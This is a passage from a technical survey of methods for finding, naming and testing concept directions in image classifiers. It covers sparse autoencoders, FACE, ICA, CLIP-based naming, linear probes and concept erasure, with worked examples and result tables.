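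The comparison describes sparse autoencoders but does not score them. Newer results for images are mixed. A sparse autoencoder did best in Kumar and Ahuja's tests, but the standard one Kaushik and colleagues examined in CLIP had few directions that responded to both images and text.

Stability across subsets also differs from stability across runs. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same pictures can produce different dictionaries. Before naming a direction, it makes sense to train several autoencoders and check that a similar direction appears in each.

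### Letting the class heads guide the search

All four methods ignore the class heads, so they can produce a dictionary like the earlier dictionary C, which reconstructs the features well but loses zebra's lead over tiger. If a dictionary can keep only two of the three axes, leaving out the second feature of the picture $(1.5,1,4)$ gives a squared error of 1 and leaving out the third gives 16, so a method that only minimizes reconstruction error drops the second.

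FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, adds a second term to the objective of NMF:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;V\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

Here $p$ contains the class probabilities for the real features and $q$ those for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when the two are equal. In our example, dropping the third feature leaves the divergence at zero, and dropping the second raises it to 0.34. The total loss is 8 for dropping the third and $0.5+0.34\lambda$ for dropping the second, so FACE would keep the second feature if $\lambda$ is above about 22.

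Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on a ResNet-34, using ten ImageNet classes and 25 concepts per class:

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

The last two columns show how much accuracy the classifier regains when the most important concepts are restored and how much it loses when they are removed, so higher is better in both. Fel and colleagues recorded logits instead of accuracy. FACE reconstructs the features least accurately but best preserves the classifier's predictions. Its divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's here, but for MobileNetV2 it is 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT. For the class "train" in another dataset, the classifier gave the right answer for 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions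 and 100% of FACE's.

By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.220 means that the reconstruction moves at most a third of the probability between classes on average. For ICE's 0.359, the limit is 42%. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet, a value of $10^{-5}$ improved the insertion and deletion scores and values of 1,000 or more made them sharply worse, but on a face dataset with four classes the best value was around $10^5$.

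For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept covers the hair and FACE's covers parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model relies on facial features, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Both terms of FACE's objective depend on $U$ and $V$ only through their product, so two non-negative dictionaries with the same product get the same score. In the stripes-and-grass example, FACE would give the same score to $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ as to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The divergence term helps the dictionary as a whole keep what the heads use, but it doesn't determine how to divide that among concepts.

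### Learning reading and writing directions together

Doumanoglou and colleagues drop the reconstruction error. They call the feature vector at each position of the last feature map a patch, and learn a set of detectors $\sigma(w_i\cdot x-b_i)$, where $x$ is a patch, $w_i$ is the reading direction of concept $i$ and $b_i$ is its threshold. The training losses favour detectors with outputs near 0 or 1 and wide margins. They also encourage each patch to activate only a few detectors, and discourage detectors that respond to almost all patches or almost none.

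The method computes each concept's writing direction with the covariance formula of Haufe and colleagues, but only over patches where that concept's detector responds. This restriction is meant to reduce mixing between concepts. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the two are negatively correlated across all patches, and a car direction estimated from all of them would include some of the tree direction with a minus sign. Another loss pushes each reading direction to be orthogonal to the writing directions of the other concepts.

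The class heads come in through a step called uncertainty region alignment. It assumes that the classifier should be undecided between classes when every concept detector is undecided. The method therefore moves each patch to a point where $w_i\cdot x=b_i$ for all $i$, gives the altered features to the classifier, and rewards directions for which the class probabilities are as even as possible. With the reading directions as columns of $R$ and the writing directions as columns of $Q$, the altered patch is

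$$x'=x-Q\,(R^{\top}Q)^{+}(R^{\top}x-b)$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that replaces the inverse when there is none. In the stripes-and-light example of the previous section, the reading direction was $(1,-1)$ and the writing direction $(1,0)$. With a threshold of 0.5, the picture with features $(3,2)$ has a reading of 1, which is 0.5 too high, so it moves to $(2.5,\,2)$. A second version of the method moves the patch to the nearest undecided point instead, here $(2.75,\,2.25)$, which also changes the lighting.

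This alignment may constrain the directions less than it seems to. The ResNet-18 has 512 directions in 512 dimensions, so if the reading directions are linearly independent, their boundaries meet at a single point, and every patch moves to that point. Whatever those directions are, we could choose thresholds that put this point where the classifier is undecided. The alignment then affects the directions only indirectly, because the other losses depend on the same thresholds.

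On artificial data with three concepts, the method recovered the true writing directions almost perfectly. Without the orthogonality loss, the error in the amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31. Neither NMF nor PCA could have found the true directions, because the directions had negative entries and were not at right angles to each other. However, the data followed the model that the method assumes.

In real networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues altered pictures step by step to increase a detector's response and compared how the features moved with the learned writing direction. In a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet, about 90% of the cosines between the two were above 0.7. This is good evidence that the two directions of a pair are correctly matched, though the altered pictures look little like photographs.

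They also compared the detectors with labelled regions in the Broden collection. These are the results for 448 directions in the ResNet-18, which classifies scenes:

| Method | Patches covered | Precision | Recall | Different concepts found | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 51% | 0.67 | 0.21 | 194 | 0.69 |
| direction pairs, nearest point | 86% | 0.83 | 0.22 | 222 | 0.59 |
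| direction pairs, writing directions | 86% | 0.82 | 0.21 | 223 | 0.61 |

Precision is the share of a detector's responses that fall on the concept it is named after, and recall is the share of that concept's patches that the detector responds to. The new detectors are usually right when they respond, but they still miss almost 80% of the concept's patches. In VGG16, their precision was no better than NMF's.

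The last column averages the absolute values of the RCAV scores introduced earlier, so a higher number means a more consistent influence. Here the directions that best match human labels influence the classes least consistently. The same was true, by small margins, in most of the other networks, but not in VGG16. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a pure concept affects a few specific classes, whereas a mixture affects many. If so, a low average isn't a fault, so we can't use this measure to choose between dictionaries.

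### When the directions found are the true ones

None of these comparisons shows whether a method finds the factors that produced the pictures. Leemann and colleagues treat finding them as a minimum requirement. They assume that a picture comes from $K$ hidden factors $z$ and that the encoder's features are $e=Dz$ for some unknown invertible matrix $D$. A method succeeds if it finds a matrix $M$ such that the entries of $Me$ are the factors, up to order and scale. The rows of $M$ are therefore reading directions.

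PCA succeeds if the factors are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, and if $D$ keeps them at right angles. But as we saw, training with linear heads doesn't fix the angles between directions, so the last condition is unlikely to hold.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any invertible $D$. It searches for an $M$ that makes the entries of $Me$ statistically independent, and succeeds if the true factors are independent and at most one has a normal distribution. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pictures fill a square in factor space. $D$ turns this square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the two writing directions. If both factors are normally distributed, the points form an elliptical cloud with no edges, and many pairs of directions would make the factors look independent.

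Real concepts, such as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns, are rarely independent. For correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues replace the assumption about how often factors occur together with one about how each factor changes the pixels. Factors have disjoint mechanisms if, in any given picture, small changes in different factors affect different pixels. They also assume a "faithful" encoder, which preserves the factors and is unaffected by pixel changes that no factor could cause.

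Suppose a picture has two pixels, $x_1$ controlled by stripes and $x_2$ by grass, and the encoder outputs $e_1=x_1+x_2$ and $e_2=x_2$. Feature $e_1$ depends on both pixels. If we use $e_1-e_2$ and $e_2$ instead, each depends on only one pixel, which separates stripes from grass. This works even if nearly every striped picture also has grass, because it uses the encoder's derivatives, not how often the concepts occur. The method searches for an $M$ that makes the pixel gradients of the new features overlap as little as possible.

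The assumption suits a bird's head and wings better than its colour and shape, which affect the same pixels. A weaker version, independent mechanisms, allows overlap as long as the changes in pixels are orthogonal. It also requires that the relative sizes of the factors' effects differ between pictures. Otherwise "left half of the sky" and "right half of the sky" could be indistinguishable from "upper half" and "lower half".

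Leemann and colleagues first checked the theory on two artificial datasets, one for each assumption, and in both cases only the method with the right assumption recovered the factors perfectly. They then trained a small classifier with six features on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, and correlated the colours of the floor and the background. The table gives a score that reaches 1 when each direction matches exactly one factor:

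| Correlation | Single units | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| weakest of three | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
| middle | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.411 |
| strongest | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

As the theory predicts, ICA scored clearly best when the factors were uncorrelated and lost its lead as soon as they were correlated. Even the best scores with correlated factors were far from 1. One reason may be that the classes depended on only four of the six factors, so training did little to make the classifier encode the other two linearly. On encoders trained to reconstruct the scenes instead of classifying them, the disjoint method was best in 11 of 12 cases, with scores between 0.51 and 0.75.

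For a realistic test, they looked for 30 directions in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds. One direction ran from black birds to white ones, and the directions from the disjoint method usually matched annotated bird attributes better than those from PCA or ICA. This is encouraging, but the true factors are unknown. The theorems also require as many factors as features, and a photograph may well have more independent properties than the encoder has dimensions.

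### Naming from the strongest examples

Even a correctly recovered direction has no name. The simplest way to name it is to look at the pictures with the largest amounts of the concept and describe what they share. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, automated this for a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image features. A language model that accepts images describes the features in each top picture that help identify its category, and another model summarises the descriptions into candidate names. A language model then scores the candidates, and the researchers discard those that are hard to see, unhelpful for telling the classes apart, or based on "shortcuts" such as the background.

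The pictures that score highest on a direction usually have several things in common. If the top ten all show zebras on grass, "stripes", "grass" and "zebra" fit equally well, though weaker examples might show which is right. Asking for features that identify the category makes "stripes" a more likely answer than "grass", whatever the direction responds to. Filtering out background concepts adds to this bias. If a classifier relies on grass, the filter hides that from someone who is checking the classifier and would want to know.

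Gong and colleagues build their final classifier from CLIP text vectors of the names, not from the named autoencoder directions themselves. They select a set of text vectors that reconstructs the image features well, and express each picture as a weighted sum of a few of them. They then drop the residual and train a new linear layer on the result. Across 11 datasets this averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear layer on the full features. The text vectors therefore retain most of the useful information, but this doesn't show that each name fits the autoencoder direction it came from.

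### Naming by overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, which produced the Broden collection, replaces the description with a measurement. It compares the region where a detector responds with the region that people labelled as a concept, over all the pictures, and computes the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one region}}$$

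The detector takes the name of the concept with the highest value. Doumanoglou and colleagues named their directions this way and counted a detector as interpretable if the value exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. A detector that responds to 4% of the grass and nothing else scores 0.04, as does one that responds to all the grass and to 24 times as much area of other things.

The method can only choose from the labels in the collection. If the collection has labels for "sea" and "swimming pool" but not "wet surface", the method may name a detector of wet surfaces "sea". Picking the best of about 1,200 concepts also makes chance matches more likely. Testing the winning label on pictures that weren't used to choose it, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do for their scores, guards against chance matches but not missing labels.

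### Names carried over from CLIP

CLIP's text encoder offers a much larger vocabulary. To use it for another classifier, we can fit a matrix $T$ so that $Th(x)$ is close to CLIP's vector for the same picture, as in the earlier experiment that translated class weight vectors into text. For a text vector $t$,

$$t\cdot\big(Th(x)\big)=(T^{\top}t)\cdot h(x)$$

so $T^{\top}t$ is a reading direction for that text in the classifier's feature space. In the other direction, $T$ carries a writing direction $v$ to $Tv$, and we can name it after the text vector with the highest cosine.

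A fitted map can produce a direction for a concept that the classifier doesn't encode. Suppose the encoder keeps stripes and discards grass, and grass appears in three of four striped pictures but only one of four others. The best linear prediction of grass from the features is then $0.25+0.5\times\text{stripes}$. The map would turn the text "grass" into half the reading direction for stripes, which becomes identical to the stripes direction once both are scaled to length 1. A good average fit between the two feature spaces doesn't rule this out, since it may come mostly from other concepts. Testing the direction on matched pictures of stripes with and without grass would expose the error.

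### Choosing the names first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, begins with names and then looks for directions to go with them:

1. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
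2. For each position on a 7 × 7 grid, a program draws a small red circle on the picture there and computes CLIP's similarity between the marked picture and each phrase. This gives one map per phrase.
3. The maps become the amounts $U$, which stay fixed, and the method finds the non-negative directions $V$ that best reconstruct the classifier's feature map.
4. For a new picture, the directions stay fixed, and the method calculates the amounts from the classifier's features without using CLIP.

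They tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, using the same kind of insertion and deletion scores as FACE:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| the same, with learned amounts instead of CLIP maps | 0.942 | 0.507 |

On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease occupy small regions, it also beat FACE on deletion, by 0.954 to 0.863. The last row of the table gives the results for ordinary NMF on the same features. Fixing the amounts clearly changes which directions the method finds, and the classifier's accuracy depends much more on the new directions than on those from ordinary NMF.

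Insertion and deletion don't use the names, so shuffling the 25 phrases among the finished directions would leave every score the same. Akash and colleagues nevertheless take the scores as evidence that the names matter. To test whether the meaning of the phrases matters, one could repeat the fit with phrases written for unrelated classes. If the scores stayed high, the benefit would come from having fixed, smooth maps and not from language.

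Features can also get a wrong name when the list lacks the right one. If the list for zebra contains "black mane" but nothing about stripes, the fit will tend to assign the stripe features to the phrase with the most similar map, which may well be "black mane". Comparing maps also can't separate properties that occur in the same place. In the electric guitar example, the map for "maple neck" falls on the neck in every picture shown. This supports "neck" but not "maple", because a detector that ignored the wood would produce the same map.

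## Testing whether a direction matches a human concept

A direction can get the name "stripes" from the pictures associated with it, from a language model, or from the closest label in a collection, but the name may be wrong in each case. Saying that a direction represents stripes in a classifier makes four claims, which we can test separately.

| Condition | What has to be true | Test | What failure means |
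|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | readings along the direction separate new pictures with stripes from new pictures without | accuracy on pictures that played no part in the fit | the layer has no linear record of stripes, or the fit was poor |
| Specificity | the readings follow stripes even without their usual company | pictures in which stripes and their company vary separately | the direction measures something that tends to accompany stripes |
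| Use | class scores respond when the amount of stripes changes | moving or erasing the concept, compared with random directions | the features contain stripes but the heads ignore them |
| Recognition | people who haven't heard the name see stripes in the examples and can predict the readings | blind naming and forced choices | the name doesn't describe what people see |

Detection, specificity and recognition concern the reading direction, while use concerns the writing direction because it depends on how the features change when the stripes change.

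### Detection

A probe's accuracy has to be measured on pictures it was not trained on. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed a ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection, such as building, dog and car. They took the features after the first block of the network's last group, which are 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers per picture. For each object, they fitted a logistic regression to 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their training pictures perfectly, but their average accuracy on 200 new pictures per object was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

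They used no penalty on large weights. When a hyperplane separates the training pictures perfectly, lengthening a weight vector that separates them always lowers the loss, so no vector is best. The direction then depends on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another common algorithm, approaches a noticeably different one. Anyone who publishes a direction from an unpenalised probe should therefore name the algorithm.

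If a linear probe does badly on new pictures, the encoder may have discarded the concept or may represent it non-linearly, and the probe's result doesn't show which. This failure is easy to see, unlike a lack of specificity, where the direction also responds to things other than the concept.

### Specificity

Suppose 49% of our pictures show stripes and grass, 49% show neither, 1% show stripes alone and 1% show grass alone. A direction that responds only to grass will classify stripes with 98% accuracy. It is wrong about every picture in the two small groups, so its accuracy averaged over the four groups is 50%, and its accuracy in the worst group is zero.

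Delzer and Bender use these proportions to build datasets in which a classifier can take a shortcut, and they judge classifiers by average and worst-group accuracy. The same measures work for concept directions. But in a validation set of 200 pictures with these proportions, each small group has only two, so the tester has to collect more pictures of stripes without grass and grass without stripes.

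Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far a probe can get on a concept's company. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Fit an ordinary probe to 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses until it has wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them.
3. Fit a second probe to separate these 50 false alarms from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test the second probe on real pictures with and without horses.

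The second probe's training set contains no pictures of horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' directions for the same concept was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, meaning properties that help to predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. The false alarms support this for some concepts. The probe for cars gave false alarms on roads and buildings, and the probe for buildings seemed to respond to the sky. The probe for dogs, however, apparently responded to features of other animals, such as fur and four legs. Dogs have these features themselves,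 whereas roads only tend to appear near cars, so this probe had found a broader concept that includes dogs.

The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy. In their published algorithm, both probes use the same 50 pictures without the concept, and this alone pulls the two directions together. The effect is easiest to calculate for differences of means. Let $a$, $b$ and $n$ be the sampling errors in the averages of the horse pictures, the false alarms and the shared pictures. If these errors are independent, equally long and much larger than the real differences, the two directions are roughly $a-n$ and $b-n$, and

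$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{\lVert a-n\rVert\,\lVert b-n\rVert}\approx\frac{\lVert n\rVert^2}{2\lVert n\rVert^2}=\frac12$$

So a cosine of 0.5 could arise even if horses and false alarms had nothing in common. A fairer comparison would use new pictures without horses for the second probe. The 74% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from new pictures, and it is enough to show that an accurate probe may not be specific.

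One possible fix is to subtract from the ordinary direction its projection onto the false-alarm direction. After this subtraction, synthetic images that maximise the "car" reading showed much less road and vegetation. At a cosine of 0.62 between the two directions, the subtraction removes 38% of the ordinary direction's squared length, and some of that may belong to the concept itself. Adding the false alarms to the training set as negative examples seems safer, because training can then preserve any part that still helps detect the concept.

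### Finding where a reading comes from

A reading is a sum over positions in the picture, so we can see which positions contribute to it. With $z(p)$ for the features at position $p$, $v(p)$ for the probe's weights there and $N$ for the number of positions, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compute

$$\phi(p)=v(p)\cdot z(p)+\frac{b}{N}$$

These values add up to the probe's output. The result is a class activation map with a probe in place of the class head.

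The maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and stretches of road. For "building", the probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture. The corners may indicate sky, and so an outdoor scene, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a sky detector should respond to the whole sky. The researchers suspect that padding at the edge of convolutional feature maps lets the network encode absolute position. They found the reliance on corners only in the maps for "building", not in the top-scoring pictures or synthetic images they also examined.

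They then compared several kinds of probe. A segmentation probe learns from outlines to produce a map that is high inside the labelled region and low outside it. A mixed probe averages the segmentation direction and the ordinary classifier's direction. Each kind also has a pooled version that uses the same weight for a channel at all 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 weights to learn.

They scored the probes on four measures, among others:

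- **Accuracy** on unaltered new pictures.
- **Hard accuracy** on the test pictures after replacing their backgrounds with random pictures that don't contain the concept.
- **Segmentation score**, the share of the map's positive values that falls inside the concept's outline.
- **Background robustness**, $1-|v\cdot\Delta z|/\lVert\Delta z\rVert$ averaged over pictures, where $v$ has length 1 and $\Delta z$ is the change in the features when the background changes.

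| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Background robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| pooled classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| pooled difference of means | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
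| pooled segmentation | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| pooled mixed | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, no probe much exceeds 60%, and the difference of means barely beats guessing. Segmentation probes do best on these images but worst on ordinary pictures. Pooling raises both accuracy and hard accuracy for every kind of probe. The pooled mixed probe is probably the best choice when outlines are available, and the pooled classifier when they aren't. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to fit one direction to both aims at once, but that direction was hard to optimise and had lower hard accuracy than the simple average.

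Reliance on backgrounds may not explain all of the low hard accuracies. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may raise or lower every reading by a similar amount. With a fixed threshold, accuracy would then fall towards 50% even if pictures with the concept still had higher readings than pictures without it. Checking how often a picture with the concept has a higher reading than one without it would distinguish this shift from reliance on backgrounds.

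The segmentation score also has no fixed baseline. A map with the same positive value everywhere scores the fraction of the image that the concept occupies, so a score of 0.23 is good for a distant cat but poor for a building that fills half the image.

Background robustness is the least useful of the four. In 100,352 dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given $\Delta z$, with a typical cosine of about 0.0025, so it would score around 0.997. That is better than every probe in the table, even though a random direction detects nothing. It would be more informative to divide the change in the reading by the usual gap in readings between pictures with and without the concept, since a random direction has almost no such gap.

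More training pictures helped the classifiers and segmentation probes but not the difference of means. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse pictures, one picture of a horse on a beach hardly changes the average, but a probe can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage that Pahde and colleagues found for differences of means, because they compared directions with the measured movement of the features, while most of these tests measure how well a direction detects a concept. As the example with stripes and light showed, a correct writing direction can be a poor detector. So a difference of means with low hard accuracy may have absorbed the background, or it may be a good writing direction tested on a task better suited to a reading direction.

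### Use, and the comparison with random directions

A reading direction can locate boats in a picture, but Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether boats matter to any class. To find out, we have to change the amount of the concept and look at the class scores.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "dog", since well over a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds. They expected a step along the dog direction to favour those classes. In pictures of dogs, it raised their probabilities about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. In several other late layers, however, the breeds didn't stand out. Probes usually separate concepts more easily in later layers, so the researchers attribute this to poor alignment with the concept. Whatever the cause, a layer can be good for detecting dogs and still yield a direction with no special effect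 on the dog classes.

An effect on the scores means little until we know what an arbitrary direction would do. With a linear head this is easy to calculate. Let $d=w_c-w_k$ be the difference between two classes' weight vectors. For a random direction $u$ of length 1 in $D$ dimensions, the effect $d\cdot u$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sqrt D}$$

In ResNet-50, a direction passes the two-standard-deviation threshold when its cosine with $d$ exceeds $2/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.044$. This threshold is very low, since a direction can pass it with 99.8% of its squared length orthogonal to $d$.

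A harder control uses directions computed from random sets of pictures, as Kim and colleagues did for the TCAV test. Suppose nearly all the variation in the features is spread equally over 20 dimensions, and $d$ lies within them. The difference between the averages of two random sets then has a typical cosine with $d$ of $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.1 would be well above the typical value for directions drawn from all 2,048 dimensions, but ordinary among these. The random sets should be the same sizes as the concept's sets, because the sampling error in the direction depends on set size.

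RCAV, the measure Doumanoglou and colleagues used to rank influence, includes a significance test of this type. The test compares how much a class's probability changes along the concept direction with how much it changes along random directions. The original version used steps along the reading direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the writing direction instead, which is the right choice because a step along a reading direction can also change the distractors.

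With linear heads, such a test has to compare the sizes of the changes. If it only counted rises and falls, it would have the same problem as TCAV scores, because with two classes even a random direction would look perfectly consistent.

The result also needs to be reported separately for each class. Delzer and Bender note that a concept can be a misleading shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. For example, water is part of the background for a ship but fills most of a picture of a lake.

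### Erasing a concept

Instead of adding more of a concept, we can remove it and check whether the classifier changes its answer. Ideally, erasure sets the reading for one concept to zero and leaves every other concept alone. Canizales and colleagues propose a method, Ortho, that makes the smallest change to the features $z$ with this effect. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ lists the readings we want, the altered features are

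$$r=z-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}z-t)$$

In the earlier example, stripes move the features along $(1,0)$ and light moves them along $(1,1)$. The reading directions are $(1,-1)$ for stripes and $(0,1)$ for light. A picture with one unit of stripes and two of light has the features $(3,2)$. If $C$ contains both reading directions and $t$ is $(0,2)$, Ortho returns $(2,2)$, the features of a picture with the same light and no stripes.

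Now suppose nobody thought to list light. With only $(1,-1)$ in $C$, Ortho returns $(2.5,\,2.5)$, the same faulty result that P-ClArC gave with the probe's normal. This removes the stripes but raises the light from 2 to 2.5, because Ortho protects only the concepts listed in $C$.

LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) uses labels to avoid this. It finds the smallest linear adjustment after which the features have no covariance with the concept's labels, so no linear classifier can detect the concept. In the original four-picture example, it shifts the features along the writing direction, turning both $(3,2)$ and $(2,2)$ into $(2.5,\,2)$. Striped and unstriped pictures end up with the same average amount of stripes, and the light stays at 2.

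A third method, SpLiCE, writes the features as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and drops the term for the unwanted concept. It also drops the residual, so the features change even if we erase no concept.

Canizales and colleagues applied these methods to five classifiers: CLIP, two versions of ResNet-18 and two of VGG19. The pictures came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has ten kinds of land use in satellite images. The concept vectors were CLIP's text vectors for 150 to 300 words. For the ResNet and VGG models, they used a fitted linear map to move the features into CLIP's space, erased the concepts there, and used another fitted map to return the features to the classifier's head.

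They searched for two kinds of concept set. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the answer when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no concept in the set can be left out.

For cars that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, the most thorough search with Ortho found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture. But in the four groups of pictures that the paper analyses most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every picture with at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones.

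The large numbers are less surprising given that, with ten classes and linear heads, at most nine dimensions of feature space affect the probabilities. All 300 concept vectors can affect the probabilities only through those dimensions, so many different words can change them in nearly the same way.

Some of the results are worth following up. Among trucks that the ResNet-18 had mistaken for something else, erasing "taxi" changed the answer in 55% of the pictures, "van" in 65% and "civic" in 75%. For deer that a VGG19 had classified as cars, erasing "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the answer in every picture. Other results are odd. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for why CLIP recognised farmland, and one explanation for ships included "sausage". The models may have learned these spurious correlations, or the text vectors may not measure what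 the words mean. Erasure shows that the classifier depends on a direction, but other evidence is needed to show that the direction matches the concept it is named after.

"Sufficient" is also too strong for some of the abductive sets. To keep the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer. They checked this by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 99% of cases for one group of pictures, but in only 53% for another, which showed rivers that a ResNet-18 had mistaken for farmland. Such failures are expected with a linear head, because a restored concept may favour another class. They prove that the contrastive explanations don't need the assumption.

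### What erasure does to other concepts

To check the erasure itself, Canizales and colleagues fitted separate probes for "horns" and "wings" and applied them to the features before and after. They used pictures with high readings for horns and low ones for wings:

| Classifier | Probe | Original features | Mapped there and back | "Horns" erased | "Wings" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | horns | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
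| CLIP | wings | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| VGG19 | horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Compared with features that had only made the round trip, erasing "horns" lowered the reading for horns by just over a third in all three classifiers, so a probe could still detect most of the concept. Erasing "wings" hardly affected the reading for horns, as it should. But it lowered the ResNet-18's reading for wings by 0.46, twice as much as erasing "horns" lowered the reading for horns, even though the pictures had little of "wings" to remove. Evidently, a text vector and a probe have different zero points.

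The round trip distorted the readings for other concepts more than the erasure did. With nothing erased, it more than halved the reading for horns in the VGG19 and raised the reading for wings from 0 to 0.33. In another check, erasing "wheels" lowered the reading for wheels from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84. We can't tell how much of either drop came from the erasure without a figure for the round trip alone.

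If the classifier's answer changes after "horns" is erased, the classifier may have used horns, the erasure may have disturbed something else, or the mapping may have damaged the features. Canizales and colleagues had a similar problem with SpLiCE on the VGG19 models. Rebuilding the features often changed the answer before they had erased anything, so they left SpLiCE out for those models. The minimum control is to run the whole procedure without erasing a concept and count how many answers change. A stronger control is to erase the same number of random directions, ideally with the same total change in the features.

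### Recognition

A researcher who fits a probe to pictures of stripes and then looks at its top examples already expects to see stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. They observe that researchers closely examine directions from unsupervised methods, because those directions have no name yet, but rarely question directions that come from labelled pictures.

In a fair test, participants are not told the name given to the direction. They see some pictures with high readings and some with low ones, and write down what distinguishes them. They then see pairs of new pictures and choose the one they expect to have the higher reading. The written descriptions show whether participants agree with one another. The second task is needed to test whether a shared description predicts the readings, because people can agree on "stripes" when the readings depend on something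 else in the same pictures.

Guessing gives an average score of 50% on such pairs. With 40 pairs, a participant needs 26 correct answers, or 65%, to score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level. We would expect the same score from someone who recognises the concept in only 30% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. A participant can therefore get a statistically significant score with a poor grasp of the direction, so the score matters more than its significance.

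The test should also include random directions. Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures that scored highest on random directions seemed to have as much in common as those that scored highest on single units. If participants do nearly as well with random directions as with the stripes direction, their success comes from a general skill at spotting patterns in pictures.

The choice of examples affects the result. The examples with the strongest readings tend to be extreme, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeat Fong and Vedaldi's advice to show pictures from the whole range of readings. They also cite a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that synthetic images made to activate a part of the network explain little more than natural pictures that activate it strongly. Natural pictures are easier to obtain, and this finding suggests they are probably good enough.

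People can also handle only a limited number of concepts at once. Canizales and colleagues report that, in a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation, the largest group preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most 8. A dictionary of several hundred recognisable directions can therefore still produce explanations with too many concepts for people to follow.

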